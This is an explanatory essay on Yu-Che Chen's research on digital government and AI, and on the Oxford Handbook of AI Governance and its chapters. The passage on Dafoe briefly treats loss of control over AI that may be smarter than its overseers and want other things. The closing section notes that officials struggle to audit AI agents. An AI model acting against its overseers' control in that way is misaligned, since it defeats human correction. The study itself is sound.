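# Yu-Che Chen and The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance

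## Who is Yu-Che Chen, and how did digital government research lead him to AI?

Yu-Che Chen is a scholar of public administration, the study and practice of how governments organise, staff and run their agencies. He directs the School of Public Administration and the Digital Governance and Analytics Lab at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, and he is one of the seven editors of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. AI governance here means the norms, policies, regulations and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Chen came to that subject fairly late. For most of his career he worked on digital government: the use of information technology by public bodies to make policy, deliver services and deal with citizens. (The research field that studies this goes by the same name.)

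Chen earned a degree in chemical engineering from National Taiwan University in 1990, then a master's in public affairs (1993) and a doctorate in public policy (2000) from Indiana University in Bloomington, according to the University of Nebraska at Omaha's profile *Yu-Che Chen, Ph.D*. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's profile *Yu-Che Chen*, after a visiting post at Indiana he taught political science at Iowa State University and public administration at Northern Illinois University, and he moved to Omaha in 2014. The academy made him a fellow in 2025. He became director of the school in July of that year, after a year as interim director.

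Chen is also president of the Digital Government Society, an international association of researchers and practitioners that holds an annual conference known as dg.o. The society's announcement *New DGS Board Members Elected!* and its *Officers* page both list Chen as president and Tomasz Janowski as president-elect, though some online profiles still list Chen as president-elect. According to the announcement, most new board members' terms run from 2026 to 2028.

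Chen and two co-authors define public governance as all the rules and actions related to public policy and services, which covers much more than legislation, including an agency's contract with a software firm. Public values are what citizens may expect government to uphold, such as fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy and efficiency. These values can conflict, as when a tax office could catch more fraud by pooling data that citizens provided for other purposes. Administrative discretion is an official's freedom to use judgement when applying rules to a case. For example, a benefits officer might accept a late form because the applicant was in hospital, but a program that rejects every late form removes that discretion.

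### The books before AI

Chen's earlier books start from the fact that a citizen's problem usually involves more than one agency. *Electronic Governance and Cross-Boundary Collaboration* (Chen and Chu, 2012) collects research on this, mostly from the Asia-Pacific region. The reviewer David Mason, quoted by the publisher, IGI Global, explained that the boundaries in the title are those between government departments and services. The cases include government-wide integration in Taiwan and citizen-centred information systems in Belgium. The lessons the editors drew from them were mostly about institutions: political and managerial commitment, institutional support, and performance evaluation.

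Two books followed in 2017. The *Routledge Handbook on Information Technology in Government* (Chen and Ahn, 2017) brought together 24 chapters on big data, social media, the Internet of Things, mapping systems and mobile phones. The book's description does not list AI among the key technologies. Chen wrote the second book, *Managing Digital Governance* (Chen, 2017), alone, and it is the best guide to his later work on AI. It addressed public managers who have to decide which technology to buy, what to use it for and how to tell whether it worked.

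In its opening chapter, *The Rise of Digital Governance*, Chen defines digital governance as the use of information and communication technologies to promote public values, through initiatives that government leads, both internally and with outside partners. He contrasts this with the older term "e-government", which roughly meant putting information and services on official websites, mainly for efficiency. Digital governance also aims for transparency, sustainability and inclusiveness, and it includes businesses, non-profit organisations and citizens as producers. Chen treats the difference as one of emphasis. His example of the partnership model is Australia's data standards for business reporting, which businesses, professional bodies and several agencies had to agree on before anyone could use them.

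"Government-led" matters in that definition. However many partners help to deliver a service, Chen leaves the final responsibility with government.

He also argues that management actions matter, building on the political scientist Jane Fountain's theory of technology enactment. In this theory, organisations and their decision-makers choose which technology to deploy and for what purpose, so the same software can have different effects in two agencies. The adoption figures he gives fit this view. Surveys of American local governments found that 83 per cent had a website in 2000 and 97 per cent in 2011, but online transactions and other advanced features spread much more slowly.

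The chapter's boldest claim is that issues outlast technologies. Unequal access to digital services and the tension between using information and protecting privacy will remain after current devices are gone, so a manager who learns to handle these issues can handle the next technology too. Chen organised the book around this principle. AI gets only a few sentences, which say it could personalise services and transform business processes.

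The claim partly holds up for AI. Chen's chapter list covers privacy, security, inclusion and performance, all of which became problems again with AI. But none of the ten chapter titles concerns software that takes part in an official's decision, which caused much of the later trouble. Two more general ideas carried over best, and both return in his handbook chapter on governing AI: technology should be judged by public values, and organisations should collaborate to meet that standard.

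### 2019 and 2020: the turn to AI

Chen turned to AI through the society's conference, dg.o. He was lead programme chair in 2019, when it met in Dubai on the theme of governance in the age of artificial intelligence, and his co-chairs were Anneke Zuiderwijk of Delft University of Technology and Fadi Salem of the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government. The three then edited a special issue on the same theme for the journal *Government Information Quarterly*. According to the University of Nebraska at Omaha's page on the *Digital Governance and Analytics Lab*, the lab changed its name from the Global Digital Governance Lab in August 2019 to mark a new interest in data analytics, and Chen began teaching a course on the public policy and governance of AI in 2020.

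At the 2020 conference, Chen and Michael Ahn, his co-editor on the Routledge handbook, presented *Artificial intelligence in government*. Ahn and Chen (2020) placed AI in a line of "frontier technologies" that had already transformed society and the public sector, then examined its distinctive attributes, its current uses in government and the challenges it would bring. They argued that government has to adapt to AI and also coordinate the wider social change that it sets off.

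There is a good case for this approach, because researchers already know a lot about how agencies adopted earlier technologies. The risk is assuming that AI is too much like them. A government website displays a rule for citizens to read, while a machine-learning system may apply the rule itself, or follow a pattern in past cases that nobody wrote down. Ahn and Chen also used "AI technologies" for a broad group that included big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things, which makes it hard to tell which effects come from AI. Within a year, Chen co-authored a paper that criticised other researchers for doing much the same thing.

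### The 2021 review

That paper, *Implications of the use of artificial intelligence in public governance* (Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem, 2021), introduced the special issue. It set out to review the research on how government use of AI affects public governance and to propose what scholars should study next. In 2022 the journal gave Chen a certificate recognizing the paper as one of its ten most downloaded articles.

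They searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, and a specialist one, the Digital Government Reference Library, for work in English from 2010 to 2020 that paired an AI term with a term such as "government" or "public sector". They left out computer science because they wanted studies of AI's consequences rather than of how to build it. The April 2020 search found 22 results in Web of Science, 47 in the library and 68 in Scopus, but they kept only the 30 Scopus results that the database ranked most relevant. An update in November added eight. This gave them 107 results, or 85 studies after they removed duplicates.

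At least two of the three authors read each abstract to check whether AI, its use in public governance and the implications of that use were all central to the study. They excluded 48 studies at this stage and read the other 37 in full. They then dropped 11 more, which had weak methods, were opinion pieces or had too little to do with the topic, leaving 26.

Zuiderwijk and colleagues treat that small number as a sign of how scarce such research was. This is partly fair, but their filters also lowered the count. They did not search for "algorithm" or "chatbot", arguing that articles of that decade on such systems would have used an AI term anyway. But they searched only titles in Web of Science and Scopus, so they could easily have missed an article with "algorithm" in its title and "artificial intelligence" only in its text. They also excluded policy and practitioner documents, where, as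 they acknowledge, much of the debate was taking place.

All 26 articles had appeared within the previous three years. Sixteen relied on literature reviews, alone or with other methods, so the 2021 paper is largely a review of reviews. Twenty-one were purely qualitative, two quantitative and three mixed. Only four mentioned a specific theory, and none tested or extended one. Only one study had made its data public. Nine discussed AI in general without specifying a type of system.

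The three authors identified nine kinds of benefit in these articles: efficiency, detection of risks such as fraud, economic gains, data processing, better services, benefits to society, better decisions, easier contact with citizens, and sustainability. They sorted the challenges into eight groups. Chen's 2017 book had already covered several of these, including poor data, agencies that resist sharing it, a shortage of skilled staff, and threats to privacy. The economic and social challenges were mostly about lost jobs, inequality, and the cost of infrastructure.

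The newer work was in the groups on interpretation, ethics and law. One of the 26 articles, by Liu and colleagues, dealt with courts that use automated risk assessments of defendants, and distinguished two kinds of "black box". A system may be opaque for technical reasons, because of how the model works, or for legal ones, because trade secret law protects the vendor's code. A court or legislature can remove the legal obstacle by changing a rule, but not the technical one. Janssen and colleagues worried that officials who rely on such systems would turn from decision-makers into mediators, passing on results they cannot explain. Justin Bullock, later Chen's fellow editor on the handbook, asked how AI would affect administrative discretion and bureaucracy as a form of government.

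The same effect often appears in both lists. Some articles expected AI to raise citizens' trust in government, while others expected it to lower it. Replacing staff is listed as both a saving and a social harm, and transparency as something AI might improve or damage. These findings don't contradict each other, since the outcome may well depend on the system, the agency and the service. But a literature made up mostly of conceptual papers and reviews can't establish when each outcome occurs or how large it is. It is enough to identify effects to look for, but not to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and Zuiderwijk and colleagues don't claim that they do. They ask readers to treat their findings with caution and acknowledge that other scholars might have drawn somewhat different recommendations from the same articles.

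### What the review asked for, and what came of it

Eight of the recommendations concern how to do research. The sharpest is against using AI as a buzzword. Many of the studies that the three authors rejected had AI in the title but were about something else, a practice they call dishonest because it hides how little real work exists. They wanted studies to specify the kind of AI, the country and the level of government, so that others could compare results. They also wanted more quantitative and mixed methods, more empirical testing, and research that explains outcomes, whereas most existing work only explored the subject. They recommended developing frameworks from the public sector rather than borrowing them from business, and publishing research data, as they had done. The last recommendation was to learn from the early years of digital government research, which had also begun with too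 little theory and rigour and had improved.

The seven recommendations on content started with theory, then turned to practical matters. National AI strategies seldom specified who would carry them out or how to measure success, so the authors asked for research on implementation plans and metrics. They also asked for evidence on how to manage risks, better ways to involve the people affected, and attention to forms of governance beyond voluntary standards and self-regulation. Finally, they asked for ways to measure the performance and impact of public sector AI, and for studies of what happens when governments scale it up.

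The special issue's editors encouraged expanded versions of thirteen conference papers, and three passed peer review. One was a survey of 379 people who had used an AI-based self-service system for administrative approvals in a district of Chengdu, China. Personalisation, attractive design and trust in government were all associated with a better experience. This was the sort of specific, quantitative study that the review called for, though it left out people who avoided the system.

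Chen's group has since met several of the requests on method. He and Ahn surveyed government employees, and the University of Nebraska at Omaha's lab page lists later projects on chatbots in state governments and on citizens' willingness to follow recommendations from a government-backed AI system. In 2025 three of the lab's fellows won a conference prize for a survey experiment on how citizens' experiences change their attitudes to AI in public services. These studies are empirical, and some examine specific systems. Unlike a literature review, an experiment can also test an explanation.

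They are also mostly studies of what people think and intend, while the request for impact measurement was about whether AI systems made agencies' decisions more accurate or fairer. Medaglia, Gil-Garcia and Pardo also listed methods of impact assessment among four priorities for future research in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Such effects are harder to study than opinions. A researcher can send out a questionnaire without much help from an agency, but comparing decisions made with and without an AI system requires access to case records, and Zuiderwijk and colleagues had already pointed to privacy and safety concerns as reasons such data are hard to get.

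## What does The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance contain, and where does it stand in the field?

The printed volume of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (Bullock, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 49 chapters in nine sections and runs to 1,077 pages. Chen was helping to edit it at about the time when he and two colleagues could find only 26 usable articles on AI in public governance. Oxford University Press began putting chapters online in 2022 and added others as they passed review, according to Princeton University Library's catalogue.

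The press's page for the Indian edition of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2025) lists the seven editors and their posts. Justin Bullock, Chen and Matthew Young work on public administration and governance. Johannes Himmelreich is a philosopher who teaches public administration. Valerie Hudson is a scholar of international affairs, Anton Korinek is an economist and Baobao Zhang is a political scientist. Korinek and Zhang had ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that grew out of Oxford University's work on the long-term risks of advanced AI.

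The editors consider how AI changes governing, as when an agency uses software to sort benefit claims. They also consider how governing institutions change AI, as when a legislature bans a use or a regulator demands tests. Governments are involved in both because they buy and run AI as well as write rules for it.

| Section | Editors | Chapters | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction and overview | Bullock | 5 | Scope of the field, ethics, history |
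| 2. Value foundations | Himmelreich | 7 | Fairness, privacy, accountability, power |
| 3. Regulatory ecosystem | Hudson | 6 | Permits, transnational rules |
| 4. Frameworks and approaches | Chen, Young | 4 | Public organisations, system safety |
| 5. Assessment and implementation | Young, Chen | 5 | Automated decisions, transparency, audits |
| 6. Governance from the ground up | Zhang | 5 | Public opinion, technology workers |
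| 7. Economic dimensions | Korinek | 5 | Unemployment, democracy |
| 8. Domestic policy applications | Himmelreich | 5 | Social security, health care, surveillance |
| 9. International politics | Bullock | 7 | US–China relations, the EU, NATO |

### The chapters Chen edited

Chen and Young's two sections take up about 170 pages. Section 4 includes a chapter by Chen and Michael Ahn on public values, and one by Bullock, Hsini Huang, Kyoung-Cheol Kim and Young on why AI governance is hard for public organisations. Bullock and Young had written a related paper with J. D. Lecy in 2019 on "artificial discretion", software that supports or replaces an official's judgement.

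The last chapter in Section 4, Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), brings in ideas from engineering. It takes seven lessons from the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which studies accidents in aircraft and other dangerous systems that software partly controls. The first is that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. For example, engineers might remove a measurable bias from a model that predicts crime. But if the police still patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will become the data for the next model, a loop that adjusting the model alone cannot break.

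Dobbe therefore asks designers to describe the whole process that a system is meant to control, including the people in it. Whoever is in control, human or machine, needs four things:

- a goal that includes safety limits
- the power to affect the situation
- a way to observe it
- an adequate model of how it works

Dobbe applies this list to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, who used a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The system influenced decisions, but it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and did not account for the harm a false accusation does to a household. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included that harm in their model, they would have seen the need for limits such as a proper way to appeal.

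That diagnosis is convincing but retrospective. Investigators had already examined all of Dobbe's main accident cases, so the cases show that the framework can describe a disaster, but not that an agency using it would have prevented one. Dobbe also concedes that the methods are hard to apply to AI, and that any formal model of a system can entrench the power of whoever draws it up.

*Assessing Automated Administration*, a Section 5 chapter by the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022), starts from the failings of human officials. Judges' sentences vary with the race of the defendant, and the outcome of a disability claim can depend on which official hears it. They argue that an AI tool should therefore be judged against the people now doing the job, not against perfection. They cite research suggesting that algorithms could cut the jailing of defendants before trial by up to 42 per cent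 with no rise in crime, and could help water inspectors find as many as 600 per cent more violators. These figures are estimates, not results from agencies that had adopted an algorithm.

They then consider five legal concerns (accountability, due process, transparency, privacy and equal protection) and conclude that none rules out government AI under current American law, even where software replaces the official. In due process cases, for example, courts weigh the private interests at stake, the risk of error and the cost to government, so a system that makes fewer mistakes for less money should do well. Equal protection law poses no barrier partly because the protection it offers is limited. People who believe an algorithm discriminated against them would struggle to prove it, since they would have to show intent or real reliance on race, and machine-learning models are hard to interpret.

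The conclusion is also specific to the United States. Coglianese and Lai expect American courts to accept a general account of how an algorithm works and what data it uses. Dobbe describes a Dutch case that went the other way, in which a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a government fraud-detection system, in 2020 for violating the European Convention on Human Rights. The court objected that the legislation did not specify which objective facts could justify labelling someone a higher risk.

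Their practical advice is more cautious than their legal argument. They say an agency should automate a task only if it has enough money and expertise, a precisely defined goal, plenty of relevant data, and good reason to think the data fit the people the system will be used to assess. The agency should then compare how well the tool and the existing process perform the task, and how each affects the people directly involved and society more widely. For high-stakes uses, they suggest public consultation, outside review, and a trial period in which the software runs alongside human decision-makers.

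Some of Coglianese and Lai's opening examples don't meet these conditions. They illustrate human error with the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Challenger disaster and the early American response to Covid-19. They don't claim that AI would have prevented any of these, and by their own conditions it would have been a poor candidate, because one-off decisions leave too little data to learn from. Routine decisions that officials make thousands of times are better examples. Coglianese and Lai point out that correcting one algorithm may be easier than retraining many officials. But until someone notices the fault, a uniform system exposes everyone it assesses to it, as happened to the Dutch families.

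Audits are meant to find such faults, and they are the subject of Inioluwa Deborah Raji's chapter, "The Anatomy of AI Audits". Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a plan she presented in 2021 to support outside auditors, with a national system for reporting incidents, a board to certify auditors and set standards, and a legal right for certified auditors to obtain data with a regulator's help. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, concluded that audits were unlikely to make algorithms accountable unless the institutions around the audits were carefully designed. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which Raji co-wrote, described audits as still extremely difficult to carry out.

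Dobbe wants audits that do not punish, because staff who fear blame hide problems. This conflicts with using audits to hold an organisation to account. American aviation handles the conflict by having one agency investigate crashes to learn from them and another enforce the rules. Governments could do the same for AI.

### Dafoe's field and Chen's

The handbook opens with a chapter by Allan Dafoe, written from a very different starting point. An earlier version of the contents, *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents*, lists him as head of long-term strategy and governance at the AI company DeepMind and president of the Centre for the Governance of AI. It also places other contributors at research centres concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

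In *AI Governance*, Dafoe uses the term "AI governance" both for the rules and institutions around AI and for the ideal that they lead to good decisions, by which he means effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. He argues that the field should be broad and ambitious enough to match the problem, since AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

Dafoe sorts the extreme dangers into four clusters. AI could increase inequality and strengthen authoritarian rule. It could make war between great powers more likely. Its makers could fail to control it. And competition could force companies and states to give up things they value, such as privacy or safety, in order to keep up. To explain where such effects come from, he looks at AI in three ways:

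- As a *general purpose technology*, like electricity, it raises productivity across the economy but displaces some workers and industries.
- As an *information technology*, it tends to favour a few large firms and changes who can monitor whom.
- As an *intelligence technology*, it belongs with bureaucracies, markets and a ruler's advisers, all of which help to solve problems but may not serve the people who rely on them.

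The last comparison comes closest to Chen's field. Dafoe treats control of AI as a principal-agent problem, in which one party must rely on another who knows more and may want something else. With AI, the agent may also be far more intelligent. Dafoe cites a 2019 paper by Young and colleagues here, probably the one on artificial discretion. He adds that AI researchers were doing nearly all the work on this problem and would benefit from social scientists' help. Scholars of public administration are obvious candidates because they have long studied how elected politicians can control expert officials.

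The two groups use some of the same cases. Dafoe and Dobbe both discuss the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft and a fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Dafoe mentions them as possible results of commercial races in which firms cut corners. Dobbe examines problems inside the companies, including weak safety procedures, a confusing flight control system and poor supervision of test drivers. The accounts are complementary, since competition can explain why a firm takes more risk, and its internal failings explain how that risk leads to deaths.

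Dafoe's chapter and Coglianese and Lai's both discuss COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Later research found that when reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect predictor can't satisfy every common measure of fairness at once, so someone has to choose between them. Coglianese and Lai see a benefit in this, because programmers have to state a system's goals exactly, which could make government more accountable. Dafoe expects more conflict, because moving a judgement from an official's head into a program that people can inspect and alter gives political groups something new to fight over.

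Elsewhere the two traditions overlap little. Dafoe cites six other chapters of the handbook, on history, ethics, economics and security, but none from the sections Chen edited. He and Dobbe also disagree about technical AI safety research. Both cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. Dafoe welcomes it as part of a move from thought experiments to practical work on existing systems. Dobbe criticizes it for focusing on the model and neglecting the people and institutions around it. He later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

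Dafoe proposes joining the two through what he calls scalable governance, which means working on present problems in ways that will also help with extreme ones later. Incident reports and independent audits are plausible examples. But the methods in Chen's sections mostly assume that an agency can test a system, see it go wrong and correct it, and that a court or legislature can step in if the agency doesn't. Neither assumption holds in Dafoe's worst cases, because an accident with a very powerful system might be irreversible and no higher authority can make the great powers stop racing.

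Dafoe uses a model from game theory to show how dangerous such a race could be. Two rivals keep raising the risk until one gives up, and on average each loses a third of what the prize is worth to them. Dafoe reasons that leaders who think winning matters as much as avoiding nuclear war might accept a 33 per cent chance of such a war. This is only an illustration, and the third is an average that can be exceeded. Dafoe thinks that real leaders, who can be overconfident or misjudge the risks, might do worse. Better procedures in a benefits office would do little about this problem, which calls for treaties and ways to check that rivals keep to them.

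### Reception and newer handbooks

The handbook seems to have few published reviews. The publisher quotes Kevin Macnish's review in *Computer Law & Security Review*, where he called the book "a fair starting point" for seeing how different disciplines view the subject. He recommended it to undergraduates and academics new to the field, and described many, though not all, of the chapters as clear and well written. This is modest praise, given that publishers choose the most favorable lines to quote. Nick Pay's *AI governance* (2025) is a three-page review of the book in *AI & Society*. Kristian Repo prepared a copy of Dafoe's chapter for a governance course in autumn 2025, which is a little evidence that the handbook is used in teaching.

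More specialised books have followed. Furendal and Lundgren (2026), in *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, present a 24-chapter volume published by Edward Elgar. They define global governance as the formal and informal arrangements through which people organise collective action beyond the nation state. Some contributors explain existing arrangements, and others use philosophy to judge them. The Elgar book therefore overlaps most with the Oxford handbook's section on international politics. Much of what Chen edited is about how an agency should run its own systems, which is outside the Elgar book's subject.

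Oxford also has a newer volume, *The Oxford Handbook of Algorithmic Governance and the Law*, in which *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* (Engstrom and Williams, 2026) covers ground close to Coglianese and Lai's. The older handbook's remaining advantage is its range. It covers theories of fairness, social security hearings and NATO in one book, though its contributors don't always refer to each other's work.

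### How well it has aged

Much of the Oxford handbook was written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Dobbe's manuscript dates from January of that year, and Coglianese and Lai's from April. Brownsword and Dimatteo (2025), by contrast, begin with the spread of generative AI such as ChatGPT in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology*. In the Oxford handbook, Dafoe cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave an 8 per cent chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years, an estimate that looks very cautious at the end of 2026.

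Coglianese and Lai's chapter is the one most outdated by the change in technology. They assume that an agency trains a model on its own records to pursue a mathematically defined goal, and their legal argument depends on this assumption. When a legislature delegates power, American courts require it to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the use of that power. Coglianese and Lai argue that a machine-learning system must have such a principle because it can't work without a precise objective. But an agency can now give a general-purpose language model instructions in ordinary English, including vague ones such as "be fair". The model's training had a mathematical objective, but that objective was not the agency's. An agency can also start with little data of its own, which weakens one of the practical barriers to hasty adoption that they describe. Their advice to compare the tool with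 the existing process still holds.

Dobbe's argument has held up better. He already described large language models as unsafe by design, because they are so complex and flexible that developers struggle to set proper safety requirements for them. His emphasis on the organisation around a system also applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, because the harm they can do depends heavily on what their operators let them access.

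In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) were still calling for government to require audits by professional auditors. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Raji's 2021 proposal suggests asking who certifies the auditors under such a law and what data they can obtain. The Illinois requirement also applies to developers, so an audit won't necessarily reveal that a county office is using a model badly, the kind of failure that most concerns Dobbe.

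Two chapters in Hudson's section anticipated the debate over licensing AI models. Hudson wrote about the principles and components of a regulatory system for AI decisions, and the lawyer Brian Higgins about the legal elements of a permit programme. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. An ordinary permit programme has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Controlling releases through voluntary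 access and export rules lets a government act quickly, but companies and the public have far fewer standards to hold it to.

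## How does Chen think governments should govern their own AI?

Chen thinks an agency should decide which public values an AI system has to serve, and then involve the people the system affects, from setting goals to checking results. He and Michael Ahn made this case in their chapter of the Oxford handbook, *Governing AI Systems for Public Values* (2022), which sets out design principles and a process framework. Chen returned to the chapter in *Multi-level Collaborative Governance Framework for Designing Accountable AI Systems for Emergency Management* (Chen, Tsai and Zendejas, 2025), which describes a process that covers the whole life of a service: goal-setting, system development, service impact and evaluation.

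They want the groups a system affects to take part, especially in setting its goals and evaluating its impact. Involving people early matters because they can't easily change a system's purpose once it exists, though they can still comment on its wording and screens.

They also want transparency at every stage. This is harder with machine learning than with ordinary software, because developers don't write the rules by hand. One remedy they recommend is explainable AI, techniques that show people how a system reached a result. Another is to make clear how the system has affected each group of people. An agency needs both, because a claimant can use an explanation to contest her own refusal but can't learn from it that most refusals are in one district.

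### The 2023 review

Chen, Ahn and Wang (2023) added much of the detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Values*. They reviewed research on public sector AI and surveyed US government employees. They cite work in fields as varied as radiology, education policy and employment law.

They sorted the values in this literature by orientation. The duty orientation covers responsibility to citizens and compliance with the law. The service orientation covers transparency, effectiveness and efficiency. The social orientation is the largest and covers accountability to the public, privacy, equal treatment and access, fairness, justice, due process, inclusiveness and security.

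Scholars have given these values very unequal attention. Chen, Ahn and Wang cite 16 works each for transparency and accountability, ten for privacy, two for efficiency and one for due process. An agency shouldn't use these counts to decide how much each value matters, because due process matters a great deal to someone who has just lost a benefit, even if few articles on AI governance discuss it.

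They used a second set of groups for the problems of governing AI and the proposed solutions:

| Group | Some of the challenges | Some of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Public values | Opaque systems, loss of privacy, unclear responsibility, discrimination in hiring | Explainable AI, privacy by design, ethical AI |
| Data | Poor data, cost, difficulty of measuring performance | Bias assessments, data audits, data-sharing agreements, oversight committees |
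| Societal governance | Job losses, weak regulation, replacement of human discretion, unequal power | Collaboration between organisations, stakeholder participation, coordinating committees |

Some of the solutions in the table are more concrete than others. An agency could commission a data audit soon, and engineers can act on privacy by design (building privacy protections into a system from the start). "Trustworthy AI" mostly restates the aim, and "levels of governance" and "task characteristics" are topics for analysis. None of the solutions deals directly with job losses. The table is still a useful check for an agency that thinks buying an explainable model is enough, since the model could rely on bad data or there could be nobody in charge of complaints.

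In their conclusions, Chen, Ahn and Wang call for a broad range of public values, link transparency to several of the governance challenges, and stress participation and collaboration as solutions.

### Screening benefit claims, stage by stage

The 2023 article divides government use of AI into four stages: setting goals, developing the system, using it in decisions and assessing the impact of those decisions. For example, a county office that wants software to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud would go through all four.

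Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The software flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. That makes 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. A phone call within two days is a nuisance, but someone whose payments are frozen for two months could lose their home. The office has to settle this with elected officials, managers, caseworkers and claimants' groups when it sets its goals. The decision affects efficiency, effectiveness, equal access and the office's responsibility to citizens.

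During development, the engineers choose the data. Records of past fraud partly reflect where inspectors chose to look. Caseworkers are likely to know this, but an outside contractor may not. Claimants can point out innocent reasons for odd-looking records, such as two families sharing an address. A privacy officer should ask whether the office needs each piece of data, and an independent reviewer should test for bias. The main values at this stage are privacy, security, fairness and transparency.

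Once the system is in use, the caseworker needs to know why it flagged a claim and have the time and authority to disregard the flag. Without these, caseworkers have formal discretion but can't use it. The claimant needs notice, reasons and someone independent to hear an appeal. Due process and accountability depend mostly on these arrangements, however good the model is.

For the impact assessment, auditors and claimants' groups should see separate results for different kinds of people. An average false alarm rate of 5 per cent could combine a rate of 3 per cent for most claimants with 12 per cent for people who filled in the form in a second language. If auditors find a gap like that, the office has to re-examine the data or the goal.

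### When values conflict

Chen and his co-authors class transparency and efficiency as "service" values and privacy and due process as "social" values, but they don't rank them, so a manager still has to decide which to put first when they conflict. If the office publishes the records behind the model, outsiders can check them for bias, but they can also read about claimants' finances. If it holds a hearing before freezing any payment, it protects due process but loses much of the time the software saved.

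Some conflicts shrink on inspection. The office could let vetted auditors see the records and publish only totals. For those that remain, the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, proposes a procedure. An agency should first define its terms and ask which values are fundamental and which matter because they serve something deeper. When only the second kind conflict, it can use three tests to discard options:

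- *Dominance* removes a system that is worse than another in some respect and better in none.
- *Supervaluationism* deals with vague words such as "transparent", and removes a system that does worse on every reasonable reading of the word.
- *Maximality* removes any system that is clearly worse than at least one alternative, even if nobody can rank the rest.

Engineers then try to improve the remaining systems. If fundamental values still conflict, the people concerned deliberate, then vote or combine their views in some other way. De Fine Licht sets six conditions for this process. It must be public, rest on reasons that others can accept, include everyone with a stake, and give them fair terms, which includes teaching them about AI. It must also allow appeals and have a body that enforces the rules. He bases this on John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is fair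 because the process that led to it was fair.

He applies the procedure to a tool that the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to decide how much support jobseekers get. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but they have instructions to follow the tool in most cases. Its neural network was 68 per cent accurate, against 66 per cent for a simpler linear model. That two-point difference could affect many people, because the service makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. But using the more accurate model seemed to conflict with the law, because Swedish officials must give reasons for decisions about individuals, and the software that explained the network's predictions could give different explanations for the same prediction.

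The service had also tested a third model, which combined a decision tree with six linear models. It was easier to interpret than the network and 74 per cent accurate. The network was worse on both measures, so the dominance test would have removed it before any committee met. De Fine Licht accepts that his framework might have favoured the third model. He also suggests the service could have had a compelling reason to keep the network, since the government had told agencies to adopt AI and simpler models may not count as AI. That suggestion is unconvincing, because the government presumably wanted AI for the sake of better services, which makes using it a derivative goal by de Fine Licht's own distinction.

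The service had not adopted any of his deliberative procedures when it launched the tool, so the case illustrates how they might apply but can't show whether they work.

Chen's emphasis on participation fits this approach, since inclusion is one of de Fine Licht's conditions. De Fine Licht's tests compare systems that already exist or that an agency could buy, whereas Chen involves people before the goal is decided, when they can still question whether the office needs a fraud model at all. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* adds that public input can improve a programme but can also lead to the rejection of a proposal the community doesn't support. Consultation is unlikely to lead to a rejection once the office has signed a contract.

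Participation can also supply information that eases a conflict. De Fine Licht cites a Danish finding that the best predictor of how long people would be unemployed was their own estimate. An employment service could therefore make its predictions more accurate by asking jobseekers for their estimates, without using a more opaque model. People's priorities can change as they learn. *What Do We Want From AI?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends deliberation partly because people's views are less likely to shift quickly once they have had time to discuss them.

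None of this guarantees a good result for the claimants in the example, because taxpayers outnumber them and even a fair meeting might vote to drop the hearings. Some protections therefore have to come from law that the meeting can't override. Chen's list includes compliance with the law and due process, but he would need to treat them as limits on the bargaining rather than as items in an unranked list.

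### From tools to agents

In a 2024 editorial, Chen and Justin Bullock argued that public administration research had treated AI mainly as a productivity tool. Companies were already trying out AI agents, which Chen and Bullock expected to become "artificial bureaucrats". They wanted scholars to prepare by asking what roles a government agency should give these agents, where they fit in its hierarchy, who directs and constrains them, and how to hold them accountable.

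Bullock and Chen identified three problems of governance. The first is unequal access and power, including the gap between public bodies and the big technology companies. The second is democratic accountability, because citizens lack the resources to challenge AI decisions and human officials are poorly placed to audit AI agents. The third is dependence, because officials may increasingly defer to these agents as they improve.

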